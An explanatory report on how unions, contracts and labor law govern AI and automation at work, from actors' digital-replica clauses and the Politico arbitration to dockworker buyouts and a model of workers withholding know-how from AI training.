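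Producers can now build a replica from ordinary footage without scanning anyone. The contract clarifies that such a replica still counts as employment-based and carries the same protections. Producers may digitally alter a performance without new consent if the change stays within what was "scripted, performed and/or recorded". "Scripted" now covers only a script the performer had received by the last day of shooting the scene, so a producer cannot rewrite the script afterwards and treat the new lines as scripted.

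The ban on using replicas during a strike applies only where the use requires consent and the performer could refuse to work. Alterations that need no consent can presumably continue, so a studio could still finish some films during a strike.

A producer that transfers a replica to another company remains responsible for the contract's protections unless the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer accepts the same terms in writing, including arbitration. This rule matters because a replica can outlast the company that made it. The union has 21 days to respond, and its right to consent is weaker because it cannot withhold approval unreasonably.

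### Directors and voice actors

The Directors Guild of America has the clause closest to a ban. Its summary, DGA (2026), says the new contract reaffirms that members' work "must continue to be performed by a person". The guild first won this rule in 2023. It protects only the job of directing, so a studio can still generate footage with AI. The new contract also gives the director control over that footage and sets up an employer-funded training program. Members ratified the contract on June 25, according to Ray (2026), in *DGA Ratifies New 4-Year Deal Aimed at Protecting Jobs Amid Industry Slump*.

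Studios must also tell a director during hiring talks whether and how a project will use AI, as TheWrap's *DGA Unveils New Labor Contract Details* reports. At that point the director can still ask for more money or turn the film down, and the studio learns about an objection before it has spent much. Writers have a looser arrangement. Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*, a comparison by an employers' law firm, describes regular meetings at which companies discuss how they use and plan to use generative AI.

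Voice actors in animation need different rules because they often perform in voices that sound nothing like their own. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. for TV Animation* (2025) lists the protections they won in the previous contract. A replica no longer has to sound like the actor's natural voice to be protected, and the term "voice actors" includes only humans. If a producer digitally alters a performance into a foreign language, the actor can earn residuals on that version. *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts* (Ray, 2026) reports that the successor contracts strengthen the AI protections. In October 2026, members approved these contracts, which run until June 2030, with 94.5 percent in favor.

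### Politico's two AI products

One of the first serious tests of notice clauses took place at the news company Politico. Its journalists' first union contract, ratified in 2024, requires the company to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that materially affect job duties or could lead to layoffs. It also requires AI used in newsgathering to meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight.

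The dispute concerned two products. "Live Summaries" posted AI-written coverage of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate at the top of the homepage, without an editor checking it. One summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which the newsroom's style guide bars, according to NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO's AI Violations*. The Capitol AI Report-Builder wrote 500-word policy reports for paying subscribers and cited Politico journalists' articles in them. One report described *Roe v. Wade* as if it might still be overturned, though the Supreme Court had overturned the abortion ruling in 2022.

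Politico said that subscribers requested a customizable summary more than any other feature. Semafor's *Politico's AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says* also reports management's view that the tool was more like a search engine than a replacement for journalists. At the July 2025 hearing, deputy editor-in-chief Joe Schatz admitted that he would not publish some of the reports as articles. But he argued that the tool was "outside the newsroom" because product and engineering teams had built it and no editor reviewed its output (Roush 2025, *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn't be held to editorial standards*). By that argument, a company could avoid a human-review clause by having no one review the output.

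The arbitrator rejected it, ruling on November 26, 2025 that Politico had broken the contract with both products by giving no notice, not bargaining and not providing human oversight. NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025) quotes him as writing that AI, "as used in these instances", could not yet rival human accuracy and reliability. He was judging tools from 2024, and a better system might meet that standard, but Politico would still have to notify the union and have an editor review the output.

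Politico's chief executive and global editor-in-chief said they respected the decision and would follow through on it, but warned staff that "we must adapt quickly" (Ponsford, 2025, *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published 'glaring errors'*). The ruling left the remedy to further talks, and in May 2026 the company agreed to shut down the Report-Builder and not to revive Live Summaries (NewsGuild, *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*). The clause gave the union only a right to notice and bargaining, but the result was the same as a right to refuse would have produced.

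Enforcement was slow, though. The union filed its first grievances in August 2024, so the ruling came after 15 months and the shutdown after about 21. The union's announcements mention no payment to the journalists. In the earlier example of AI that saves 175 a year, a firm that ignored the clause for 21 months would save about 306, just enough to cover its set-up cost of 300. If the only penalty is having to stop, a firm loses little by breaking such a rule, and one with a smaller set-up cost would profit. The possibility of large damages makes the actors' clause a stronger deterrent, even though its standard is vaguer.

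### What US law requires without a clause

Most US workers have no contract clause on AI. Those with a union can still rely on the National Labor Relations Act, the 1935 law that makes employers bargain in good faith over "terms and conditions of employment". The law doesn't require the two sides to agree. If talks reach a genuine deadlock, the employer can generally carry out its final offer, so the duty to bargain gives workers time and information but not a veto.

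The duty to bargain can cover a decision or only its effects. An employer that plans layoffs almost always has to bargain over effects such as severance pay and the order of dismissals. But by then it has made the decision, and the union has little left to bargain with. Whether the employer must also bargain over the decision depends mainly on two Supreme Court cases.

In *Fibreboard Paper Products Corp. v. NLRB* (1964), a manufacturer dismissed its unionized maintenance workers and hired a contractor to do the same work in the same plant. The Supreme Court held that the company should have bargained first, because the change did not alter its basic operation and was meant to cut labor costs, which bargaining could have addressed. The workers got their jobs back, with back pay for a period when the company had also been paying the contractor.

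*First National Maintenance Corp. v. NLRB* (1981) reached the opposite result. A cleaning company ended an unprofitable contract with a nursing home and dismissed its workers there. The Court ruled that the company had to bargain over the effects of closing part of its business, but not over the decision itself. It said bargaining over such decisions should be required only where the benefit to labor relations outweighs the burden on the business. It expressly left other kinds of decisions, including automation, for later cases.

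Replacing the ten people in the running example with AI to save 400 looks much like *Fibreboard*, because the firm does the same work for the same customers and makes the change only to cut costs. A firm that uses AI to offer something new has a good argument under *First National Maintenance*, and so might one that would go out of business without AI. Many real cases will have features of both decisions. The executives whom Baslandze and colleagues surveyed credited innovation more than cost cutting, so employers will often be able to name a reason other than labor costs. The union usually won't know enough about how the employer made the decision to challenge it.

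The few precedents on automation favor unions but are of limited help. In two early cases, the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, required printing businesses to bargain before replacing workers with machines. Both predate *First National Maintenance*. In 2003 a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that a cinema chain should have bargained before dismissing its projectionists. The chain had installed the automated projectors years earlier, so it was hard to argue that the dismissals were about anything but labor costs.

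The Board has not yet decided a case about layoffs caused by AI. In May 2025 SAG-AFTRA filed a charge against Llama Productions, arguing that the company should have bargained before it used AI in place of human voice actors. Some unions have withdrawn such cases because they feared the Board's current members would set a precedent against them.

An employer can also avoid the duty to bargain over certain changes by negotiating a management-rights clause, which lets it make them alone. The Board has switched back and forth on how specific the wording must be. Under the stricter test, the clause must clearly and unmistakably waive the union's right to bargain over AI, while under the looser one a general clause may be enough.

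The Politico case shows how an explicit clause can add to the Act's protections. The company had launched a new product that subscribers had asked for, and it said no journalist's job was at risk. Under the Act alone, it would probably have had a strong argument that it did not have to bargain over the decision. But the contract required notice whenever a tool materially affected job duties, whatever the firm's motive.

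### Works councils in Germany

German law gives employees a say over technology even without a union contract. Under the Works Constitution Act, employees at a workplace with at least five staff can elect a works council, which is legally separate from the unions. The employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technical systems designed to monitor employees' behavior or performance. The Federal Labor Court applies this rule to any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. Since most workplace software records who did what and when, the rule covers many AI tools not meant for surveillance.

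If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair makes a binding decision. The works council can therefore refuse until the board rules, and it can ask a court to stop an employer that goes ahead early. A 2021 reform also requires employers to inform the council when they plan to use AI and lets the council consult an outside expert at the employer's expense.

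The works council's right to consent covers monitoring, not job losses. In 2024 the Hamburg labor court rejected a works council's attempt to stop employees from using ChatGPT through their own accounts. The court's reason was that the employer had no access to the data and so could not use it to monitor anyone. The same use might have needed the council's consent if the company had supplied the accounts.

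At companies with more than 20 employees, the employer must negotiate with the council over major changes to the business, including fundamentally new working methods. The council cannot block these changes, even when they lead to job losses, but it can usually force the employer to accept a "social plan" that compensates employees harmed by them. If the two sides disagree on the amount, the conciliation board sets it, taking into account what the company can afford.

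Suppose AI replaces the ten workers in the running example, whose pay drops from 100 to 40 each in new jobs, and the board awards each of them 30. The firm goes ahead because it keeps 100 of its saving after paying the 300 award, but the workers still lose 300 in total. With a right to refuse, they would have blocked the AI, as in the earlier consent example. A US employer in the same position could owe its workers only a period of bargaining.

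## Contracts that sold the right to automate

A German works council can make an employer pay for job losses but cannot prevent them. A union that can prevent them may agree to them in exchange for money. In such a buyout, workers give up a restriction, the firm automates, and part of the saving goes to the people who lose work. This is the joint bargain over pay and jobs from "Why the timing of the bargain decides whether firms invest", except that workers get money instead of a promise to keep them on.

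Suppose the union contract in the running example bans AI, and the ten workers could find other jobs paying 70. They would lose 300 in total and the firm would save 400, so both sides gain at any price between 300 and 400. With equal bargaining power they settle on 350, and with β at 0.1 they settle on 310. If the other jobs paid only 40, the workers would lose 600 and no price would suit both sides, as in the earlier consent example. But if five of the ten were about to retire anyway, the loss would fall to 300. Buyouts cost much less when jobs are cut as people leave, and most of the buyouts below relied on this.

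A buyout also needs a restriction that costs the firm money, some idea of what lifting it is worth, and a way to make each side keep its promise. Some unions have no such restriction to sell. An account from the National Academy of Arbitrators describes a 1962 dispute over New York's rule requiring 20 men per gang for general cargo, while many southern ports had no minimum gang size.

### The West Coast docks, 1960

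By the 1950s the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU) had built up rules that slowed ship loading. Cargo that arrived on a pallet had to come off it, touch the dock and go back on. A sling could carry no more than 2,100 pounds, and eight men had to work in the hold at each hatch. According to Keesling's *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends* (1979), the union was willing to deal because trucks and railroads were taking coastal cargo from the ships, and its leaders feared that the government might impose something worse. In 1957 they decided informally to let employers "buy out the property rights" that longshoremen held in these rules.

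The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) gave employers the right to change work methods and use labor-saving machines, as long as they did not speed up the individual worker. The minimum crew in the hold fell to four, with extra men for cargo moved by hand. In return, the employers paid $5 million a year for five and a half years into a jointly run fund, on top of $1.5 million already collected. The fund paid for retirement and other benefits, and for a guaranteed minimum number of paid hours a week.

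The guarantee covered work lost to the new methods, but not work lost to a fall in trade. If the money ran short, the benefits shrank in proportion. The agreement also protected employers, because a stoppage that broke it could reduce their payments by up to $13,650 a day, about one day's share of the annual $5 million. Workers therefore stood to lose money if they broke their promise not to reopen the deal, which eased the hold-up problem.

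The table uses the employers' figures as Keesling reports them. Dry bulk cargo counts at a fifth of its weight.

| | 1960 | 1965 | 1970 | 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo (million tons) | 19.9 | 26.7 | 39.5 | 56.5 |
| Hours worked (million) | 23.8 | 24.4 | 19.7 | 12.0 |
| Tons per hour (1960 = 100) | 100 | 131 | 240 | 561 |
| Labor cost per hour | $4.13 | $5.31 | $6.94 | $15.53 |
| Labor cost per ton | $4.94 | $4.85 | $3.46 | $3.31 |

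In the first five years output per hour rose by 31 percent, but trade grew even faster, so total hours rose slightly and the hours guarantee was hardly needed. According to FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, the $13 million left in the fund was paid out in bonuses of $1,200 each.

FoundSF puts the employers' savings over the contract at about $200 million. Keesling's figures imply savings of about $130 million in labor costs by mid-1966, if output per hour would otherwise have stayed at its 1960 level. The fund's $29 million was 15 to 22 percent of these amounts. That share is closer to the β of 0.1 that Jäger and colleagues consider realistic than to 0.5, but it leaves out the longshoremen's wage increases, some of which they might have won anyway.

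The rise in output per hour had several causes. Hartman's *Collective Bargaining and Productivity*, the standard study of the agreement, traces how the union moved from restrictive work rules to a deal that raised efficiency. Much of the later increase came from containers, which ports without such a deal also adopted. Keesling warns that the productivity indexes are crude because the mix of cargo changed.

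At first, employers used their new freedom to get more work out of each man rather than to buy machines. This makes economic sense, because cheaper hand labor weakens the case for buying forklifts. In 1963 the union's president, Harry Bridges, demanded that mechanization be compulsory, and in June 1965 an arbitrator ordered the employers to supply more forklifts and winches. Air Freight News' *Can a book written about the 1960s negotiations offer a path* (2023) bases this account on histories by Marc Levinson and by Lincoln Fairley, the union's former research director.

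### Coal, 1950

John L. Lewis, who led the United Mine Workers, wanted a smaller workforce on higher pay and encouraged the mines to mechanize. He had no ban on machines to give up in bargaining, but he could offer mine owners peace after years of strikes. The soft-coal agreement of March 1950 left the owners free to mechanize and raised the royalty they paid into the union's welfare and retirement fund from 20 to 30 cents a ton. The royalty rose to 40 cents in 1952.

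Between 1950 and 1960 the number of soft-coal miners fell from about 416,000 to 169,000, while output fell from about 516 million tons to 416 million. Demand fell because railroads were switching to diesel and households to oil and gas. If output per miner had stayed at its 1950 level, that drop would have eliminated some 80,000 jobs. The other two-thirds of the job losses came from output per miner roughly doubling.

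The royalty did nothing to slow this, because mine operators owed the same amount per ton whether the coal was cut by machine or by hand. It did make the fund less dependent on employment. If operators had paid the royalty on every ton, the fund would have received about $155 million in 1950 and $166 million in 1960, although the number of miners had fallen by 59 percent.

The fund had promised more than its income could cover. In the early 1960s it cut pensions from $100 to $75 a month and withdrew health cards from miners who had been out of work for more than a year. The laid-off miners had no job guarantee and no right to severance pay, so the people who lost most from mechanization were the first to lose the benefits it funded.

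### New York's newspaper printers, 1974

New York's newspapers had good reason to pay their printers to give up restrictive work rules. The printers controlled the composing rooms, where type was set, and had shut the city's papers for 114 days in the winter of 1962–63. Their union also defended "bogus" work, which meant resetting advertisements that had arrived ready to print, then throwing the new type away. BLS (1971), a US government survey of work-rule settlements, covers bogus typesetting, the West Coast docks and the musicians' recording fund.

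In 1974 the union's local president, Bertram Powers, signed an eleven-year agreement with the *Times* and the *Daily News*. It let the papers automate typesetting as they liked and guaranteed about 1,800 printers jobs for life. The *Times* last printed an edition from metal type in July 1978.

The running example can show what such a guarantee costs. Suppose the firm guarantees all ten jobs, two people retire at the start of each contract period, and the rest have no other work to do.

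| Period | People still on the payroll | Firm's cost with AI | Saving compared with 1,000 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1,400 | −400 | −400 |
| 2 | 6 | 900 | 100 | −300 |
| 3 | 4 | 700 | 300 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 5 | 0 | 300 | 700 | 1,200 |

The firm needs three periods to break even, so it would accept these terms only if it expected to stay in business and keep using the system for longer than that. It recovers its money sooner if it finds useful work for the ten workers or pays them to leave. An idle worker costs 100 a period and could earn 40 elsewhere, so any payment between 60 and 100 for each remaining period makes both the worker and the firm better off. The longshoremen's 1966 contract similarly paid men to leave. It offered $13,000 to those 62 or older with at least 25 years in the industry, and deducted $83.33 for every month they stayed after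 qualifying, up to a total of $3,000.

### The East and Gulf Coast docks, 2025

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), the union on the other coasts, has chosen to keep its main restriction on automation. After a three-day strike in October 2024, it won a six-year contract that raises top hourly pay from $39 to $63. Almost 99 percent of voting members approved the contract, according to Fortune (2025). The union's president, Harold Daggett, claimed "full protection against automation" in the ILA's announcement.

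The *Master Contract* published by the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), the employers' association, allows "no fully-automated terminals developed and no fully-automated container handling equipment used" until the contract expires in September 2030. It defines "fully-automated" as "devoid of human interaction", so the ban doesn't cover a machine with a person at the controls. IHS Markit reported that the previous contract also prohibited full automation.

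For partial automation, the contract turns the question into one of staffing:

- Ports may not use remotely operated cranes to move containers between ship and shore.
- New cranes that stack containers in the yard may be remote-controlled, but an ILA member must control the movement of the cargo.
- While a terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time, it needs at least one operator for each of these yard cranes. When it is serving only ships, the number is left to local talks.
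- An employer must settle staffing and worker protections before it buys any other new technology that affects jobs. Local talks may last 120 days, a joint committee then has 30, and after that an arbitrator decides.

The last rule is unusual because it forbids the purchase until the two sides have a deal. This avoids hold-up and gives the union a say before the decision is final. The union cannot permanently block partial automation, because the arbitrator's award is binding. If an outside auditor finds an employer in breach, the employer owes the local container royalty fund $10,000 a day, and the union can withhold labor if the employer refuses to admit the violation.

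The container royalty dates from a November 1960 arbitration award, which the contract reprints. Containers packed away from the pier by people outside the union had taken work from longshoremen, so the arbitrators put a charge on those containers. The charge rose with the amount of work the ship displaced, from 35 cents a ton on ordinary ships to 70 cents on partly converted ones and a dollar on ships fitted mainly for containers.

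The dollar rate still applies, though consumer prices have risen more than tenfold since. Later contracts added other charges, and the total is now $5.60 a ton, or $112 for a container with 20 tons of cargo. Two of the charges pay cash supplements to workers, two pay for health care, and the rest supports local benefit plans, training and container-packing stations at the ports.

Unlike the coal royalty, the container royalty falls only on the method that replaces union labor, as a fee on AI use would. It was far too small to make shippers go back to packing at the pier, so it transferred money without slowing the spread of containers. It has lasted more than 60 years because containers are easy to count and have to cross a dock. But in 2015 the employers and the union cut the charge to 55 cents for some trade with the Caribbean, out of concern for carriers' ability to compete (see "When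 production moves to firms that are not bound").

### Are automated terminals more productive?

How much a firm will pay to lift a restriction on automation depends on what it could gain by automating, and for ports that gain is in dispute. *Container Port Automation*, a 2021 report by the OECD-linked International Transport Forum, is the best-known independent assessment. It found that automated ports are "generally not more productive than their conventional counterparts", as quoted in the shipping magazine Hansa (2021). McKinsey's *The future of automated ports* reached a similar view from an industry survey, in which respondents thought fully automated ports were generally less productive. Returns at some automated ports fell up to one percentage point short of the industry's usual 8 percent. The port economists Rodrigue, Notteboom and Pallis write that the expected gains, with operating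 costs 25 to 50 percent lower and productivity up to 30 percent higher, "remain unfulfilled".

*Port Infrastructure* (2024), by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, is more cautious. GAO interviewed 34 ports, terminal operators, unions and suppliers, and found too little research to draw broad conclusions. Most interviewees said automation can increase capacity, partly because automated cranes stack containers closer together. But two operators said their automated equipment was still slower than conventional equipment after several years. A few American ports and operators thought it could take 10 to 20 years or more to recover the cost, when the machines would be near the end of their working lives. Simpler technology, such as gates that read a truck's details automatically, had much clearer benefits.

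The evidence in favor of automation is mostly about cost and reliability rather than speed. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Container Terminal Automation* reports that early adopters had underestimated several benefits, including the end of labor disruptions and, by a small margin, the cut in labor costs. An automated terminal can be cheaper to run even if it moves no more containers per hour. Operators also keep investing. In 2021 the Forum counted 53 terminals with some automation, and Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Automated Container Terminals, 2025* lists 76, about 9 percent of the world's main container terminals, though the two counts may use different definitions. Automation is most common at big terminals, so simply comparing automated terminals with the rest can mislead in either direction.

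The ILWU accepted automated terminals on the West Coast in 2008 in return for better benefits, and estimates of the effect on jobs depend on who paid for them. The Pacific Maritime Association's *PMA-ILWU Contract* cites a study that found paid hours grew more than twice as fast at automated terminals as at others between 2015 and 2021. A study for the union found that automation at two terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach had eliminated nearly 5 percent of about 13,000 jobs, according to SupplyChainBrain. Both could be right, because an automated terminal can draw cargo, and therefore hours, from other terminals while the port as a whole needs fewer people per container.

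If full automation brings terminals little benefit, employers would not have paid much to remove the ILA's ban on it, which may be why the union kept the ban. The limits on remote-controlled cranes probably matter more, because without them one person in an office might supervise several cranes.

### Who the buyouts left out

The 1960 agreement covered "present fully registered" longshoremen and clerks. The B men, a permanent second tier, took the jobs that registered men did not want, and casuals, hired by the day, ranked below them. In *B Men and Automation*, Weir (1967), a fierce critic of the deal, notes that every ton handled added money to the fund, but the men eligible for its benefits handled little more than half of the tonnage. B men paid dues but had no vote. Weir also reports that accidents rose by 20 percent in the agreement's first year, while they fell slightly on the East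 Coast, and he blames the heavier workload. His account is partisan, but the contract's wording confirms that it excluded B men and casuals.

Fairley defends the agreement by arguing that nobody was laid off. The number of registered men on the West Coast fell by 10 percent between 1960 and 1970, from 16,002 to 14,381, while the East and Gulf Coasts lost 35 percent. This comparison makes the agreement look better than it should, because the West Coast also had growing trade with Asia and military shipments for the Vietnam War. It also counts only registered men, so it would not include casual workers who stopped getting work.

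The ILA's contract has a milder form of the same division. New dockworkers now earn $30 an hour, while those with at least four qualifying years earn $54, though newcomers eventually reach the top rate.

### After the guaranteed group retires

A guarantee to current workers protects them but leaves the union with less to bargain over once they have gone, as the West Coast union soon found. Its 1966 contract renewal provided $6.9 million a year, mainly for retirement and other benefits, and dropped the hours guarantee. Weir reports that 42 percent of voting members opposed it. Container traffic on the coast grew from 494,000 tons in 1960 to 8.7 million in 1970, and total hours fell sharply.

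Starting in July 1971, about 15,000 longshoremen struck for a total of 134 days, mostly over who would pack containers and how much work employers would guarantee. The union had also demanded an end to the mechanization fund. *Wage Chronology*, a 1974 publication of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, reports that registered men won a guarantee of 36 paid hours a week and B men 18, with the employers' liability capped at $5.2 million a year. The employers also agreed to pay a dollar a ton on containers that other workers packed near the ports, but a federal judge struck down the charge within months. The union had sold its work rules in 1960, and it found winning back control over work harder than defending rules it already had.

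The printers never made a second deal of this kind. Nobody replaced the 1,800 as they retired, and by 1987 their national union had merged into the Communications Workers of America. In coal, the obligations outlasted the jobs, and in 1992 Congress had to pass a law that made present and former mining companies pay for retired miners' health care.

### Office work has no dock gate

These deals suit AI best where a union can still block its use. West Coast dockworkers could block automation because every ship had to dock somewhere and one union covered the whole coast. An employer who wants to automate office work can move it to another office or a contractor, and AI often arrives in an update to software the firm already uses. A union with an AI clause, like the one at Politico, could sell its rights under the clause instead of enforcing them.

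An employer adopting AI also has less need to buy labor peace from its workers. A crane that takes 10 to 20 years to repay its cost is a poor investment without that peace, but a firm that rents its AI by subscription has little money at stake in a dispute.

Productivity gains were hard to measure even on the docks. The West Coast employers kept elaborate productivity records from 1960 to 1963, then abandoned them as statistically unacceptable. The employers and the union had avoided the problem by agreeing on a fixed sum. Office work usually has no standard unit of output like the ton, and it is also hard to track. The ILA's contract gives certain computer work to the union's clerks, but the two sides are still promising to develop a method for confirming who does it.

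A fixed sum can become outdated when the technology is changing fast. In 1960 West Coast longshoremen sold a general right to use machines, at a price set when containers carried only a small part of the cargo. East Coast arbitrators handled this better by letting either side seek a new rate if the effect of containers on jobs changed substantially. An AI buyout could include a similar clause, such as one that raises the payment once AI does more than a set share of the work, but the two sides would first need a way to measure that share.

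## Who controls the data that trains the AI

Unlike a container crane, AI often learns from the people whose work it takes over, so workers have data to bargain over as well as their labor. Cullen and colleagues give several examples in the September 2025 draft of *Labor as Capital*. AI suppliers often ask a client for recordings of its best customer service agents, so an assistant can copy how they solve problems. Office software can record an employee filing an expense report and then automate the task. Researchers trained a medical language model, NYUTron, on ten years of notes by doctors and nurses at NYU Langone.

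US law generally gives employees no explicit rights over records of their work. Employers own the copyright in what people produce on the job, and state privacy laws often exclude data created at work. Cullen and colleagues cite a 2024 OECD survey in which 75 percent of US firms said they collected data on workers through monitoring tools. Of those firms, 90 percent gave workers no way to opt out.

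Consent rules for digital replicas cover only AI that imitates an identifiable person. An assistant trained on the work of a whole call center, or a video model trained on the performances of thousands of actors, may take work from those people without imitating any one of them.

### Why informed workers hold back

*Labor as Capital* models one firm and several workers over two periods. In each period the firm bargains over pay with each worker separately, and the workers then decide how much of their know-how to reveal in work that the firm records. The firm trains an AI system on the first period's records and can use it in the second period if a position stays empty.

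Two limits on contracts drive the results. The firm cannot write a contract for know-how it hasn't yet seen, so a worker's first-period pay doesn't depend on how much that worker reveals. The two sides also cannot commit in the first period to pay in the second. When the firm owns the records,

second-period pay = β × (what the worker can produce − what the AI can produce in the empty position)

and pay is zero if the AI can produce more than the worker. The formula leaves out the worker's outside option, which the model sets to zero.

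When workers reveal know-how, they improve the AI and lower their later pay without raising their current pay, which the two sides have already settled. Workers reveal it only because hiding it takes effort, such as keeping notes out of shared folders or avoiding recorded channels. They hide know-how until the effort of hiding any more would outweigh the later pay it protects.

In the running example, pay fell from 100 to 50 once the firm could fall back on AI. A worker who could prevent this by hiding know-how would do so if the effort cost less than 50, assuming the worker values later pay as much as current pay. This reverses the usual hold-up problem, since the worker invests by revealing know-how and the firm claims part of the return. Workers who don't know that the firm can train AI on their records reveal everything, and the firm gains at their expense.

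A worker's choice to hide or reveal know-how also depends on what colleagues do. Suppose hiding costs 10 and the AI can learn the job from either of two workers. If one reveals everything, the other gains nothing by hiding and is better off saving the 10. If one hides, the other can protect 50 of later pay by hiding too. Both could therefore hide or both reveal, depending on what each expects the other to do.

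### When the firm loses too

Suppose the AI can learn a job only from the one person who does it, and that person hides enough to make the AI useless. The work is then worth 120 in the first period instead of 160, and hiding takes effort that the worker counts as a loss of 10. After subtracting the 40 the worker could earn elsewhere, the surplus is 70 instead of 120. Each side gets 35 from the first period instead of 60, and the second period is the same as without AI. The firm would have been 25 better off if it could not have trained AI on the records. Promising not to train on them would help the firm only if the worker believed the promise.

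In an extreme version of this result, Cullen and colleagues prove that the firm and every worker lose if workers can hide everything at no cost, everything they reveal improves the AI, and the AI never outperforms any of them. Workers then reveal nothing, so the firm produces nothing in the first period and the AI learns nothing.

Few people could hide everything they know and keep their jobs, so real losses would be smaller than in the example. If hiding cost the worker more than 50 in the example, the worker would reveal everything and the firm would gain from the AI. Workers seem to have know-how they could hide. In a survey by Cullen and colleagues, more than 80 percent of respondents said they knew things about areas like client relations and project management that their employer had not documented. About 60 percent had useful work information in personal messages or personal AI account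 histories. But 70 percent said their employer monitored their communications, which makes hiding harder.

### A ban, individual ownership and joint ownership

The model compares the firm's ownership of the records with a ban on surveillance, ownership by each worker, and ownership by all the workers together.

Suppose two people do the same job. As before, each person's work is worth 160, each could earn 40 elsewhere, and β is one half. Either person's records are enough to train an AI that does the job for 60, with no set-up charge. The firm can then move both people to work that AI cannot do, worth 100 each. Each old job then yields 100 after the firm pays for the AI, and each person's new work yields another 100, for a total of 200 per person. The table shows how the two sides divide this in the second period, when the records already exist.

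| Who controls the records | Value per worker | Worker's pay | Firm keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, because of a ban | 160 | 100 | 60 |
| The firm | 200 | 70 | 130 |
| Each worker separately | 200 | 70 | 130 |
| Both workers jointly | 200 | 120 | 80 |

If the firm owns the records and its talks with one worker fail, the AI still does the old job and earns the firm 100. The surplus is 200 − 40 − 100 = 60, so pay is 70. If each worker owns their own records, the right to sell them is worth nothing to either worker, because if one refuses, the firm can train the AI on the other's. If the two workers own the records jointly, a refusal leaves the firm with neither workers nor AI, so the surplus is 160 per worker and pay is 120.

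The result depends on who controls the records. If the firm owned them, two workers who bargained jointly over pay would still get only 70 each, because the AI could do both old jobs without them.

Individual ownership removes the reason to hide know-how. Workers who leave take their records with them, so revealing more cannot weaken their own bargaining position. It can weaken a colleague's, but workers who sell their records don't take that into account. The firm and its workers both do better under joint ownership than under a ban. The firm does best if it owns the records and its workers reveal everything, so it has little reason to offer joint ownership unless it expects them to hide a lot.

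Cullen and colleagues prove that individual ownership can leave every worker worse off than a ban, but the proof assumes at least three workers with equal skills and interchangeable records. With only two workers, the firm would pay extra in the first period to get a second set of records, because the owner of the only set could demand 140. In the example, the extra is 35 each, slightly more than the 30 that each loses later. With three workers, the firm would still get two sets without any one of them, so it pays no extra.

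The ranking also depends on whether one worker's records can stand in for another's. If the AI needed both sets, each worker could block it alone and would get 140. The firm would keep 60 per worker, no more than under a ban, and would not adopt the AI at any β above one half. Individual ownership would then cause the hold-out problem described in "Bans, consent and notice: rules on when AI may be used". Records of routine calls probably overlap a lot, but those of specialists in different fields may not.

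### Experts, novices and other sources of data

The model treats the union as a single party that maximizes its members' total gain, which leaves out conflicts among them. Suppose one worker is an expert, the other is a novice, and only the expert's records are good enough to train the AI. If the expert sold them alone, the expert would get 140 and the novice 70. Joint ownership with equal pay would give each 120, so the expert would want to leave the pool and the novice would want to keep it. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that such differences in the value of workers' data could cause significant friction within a union.

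The model also leaves out other sources of data. A firm might buy a system trained on another company's records, or pay contractors to demonstrate the job. If such a system cost 90 per job instead of 60, the firm would have a fallback of 70 per job, and joint owners would get 85 each instead of 120. If the system cost 60, joint owners would get 70, the same as if the firm owned the records. Joint ownership therefore benefits workers only to the extent that their records improve on the firm's best alternative.

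Cullen and colleagues expect AI to keep needing examples from people who know a particular firm, its clients and its procedures. If general models come to need little more than a company's manuals, joint ownership will be worth less and workers will not be able to protect themselves by hiding what they know.

### Two experiments with survey takers

Cullen and colleagues also tested whether workers hold back when they learn how firms can use their data. For the September 2025 draft, they recruited 1,039 full-time US workers through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. They randomly assigned each person to watch one of two videos, both about two minutes long. Both described AI that handles customer calls, files expense reports and makes slides, but only one explained that AI can learn these tasks from records of people doing them.

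Participants then said whether they would share five kinds of know-how with their employer, such as written documentation or a recorded demonstration. On average across the five, 13 percent of the control group were unwilling, compared with 17 percent of those who had learned about AI training. The second group was not significantly more likely to say they would work more slowly or less well under monitoring.

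Because the participants earned money from surveys, the researchers could also offer them a real choice about their own data. They asked permission to use that day's answers to develop an AI that could take surveys. In the control group, 95 percent agreed, compared with 92 percent of those who had seen the training video. The difference was only marginally statistically significant.

The researchers also asked what participants would charge for a 100-minute survey to train such an AI. The average was $49 in the control group and $63 after the training video, but the difference could be due to chance. Other participants, chosen at random, read a reminder that the researchers might use someone else's data if the price was too high. They asked for much less, $37 in the control group and $42 after the training video. Competition among individual sellers would push down prices in the same way.

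A later version, the March 2026 draft, found a much larger effect. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, the researchers offered 971 Prolific participants a $10 bonus for their past survey data. Among those who had seen the training video, 41 percent refused, compared with 25 percent of the control group. Those who had seen the video were also less willing to take part in future surveys at their existing pay. The effect may have been larger because the new video said that participants' own survey answers could train AI.

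Because participants were randomly assigned to videos, the experiments show that the information itself made people less willing to share, and in the later one some gave up money rather than share. They don't show that employees would hide know-how at work. A survey taker can refuse with one click, while an employee who stops documenting cases may annoy colleagues, let down customers or lose a promotion. Participants also answered within minutes of the video, and the effect may fade. The first experiment's sample was unusual too, since 72 percent of participants managed someone and 34 percent were unionized, nearly three times the share of US workers with union contracts. Neither experiment tested the theory's other claim, that pay falls once the AI has learned the job.

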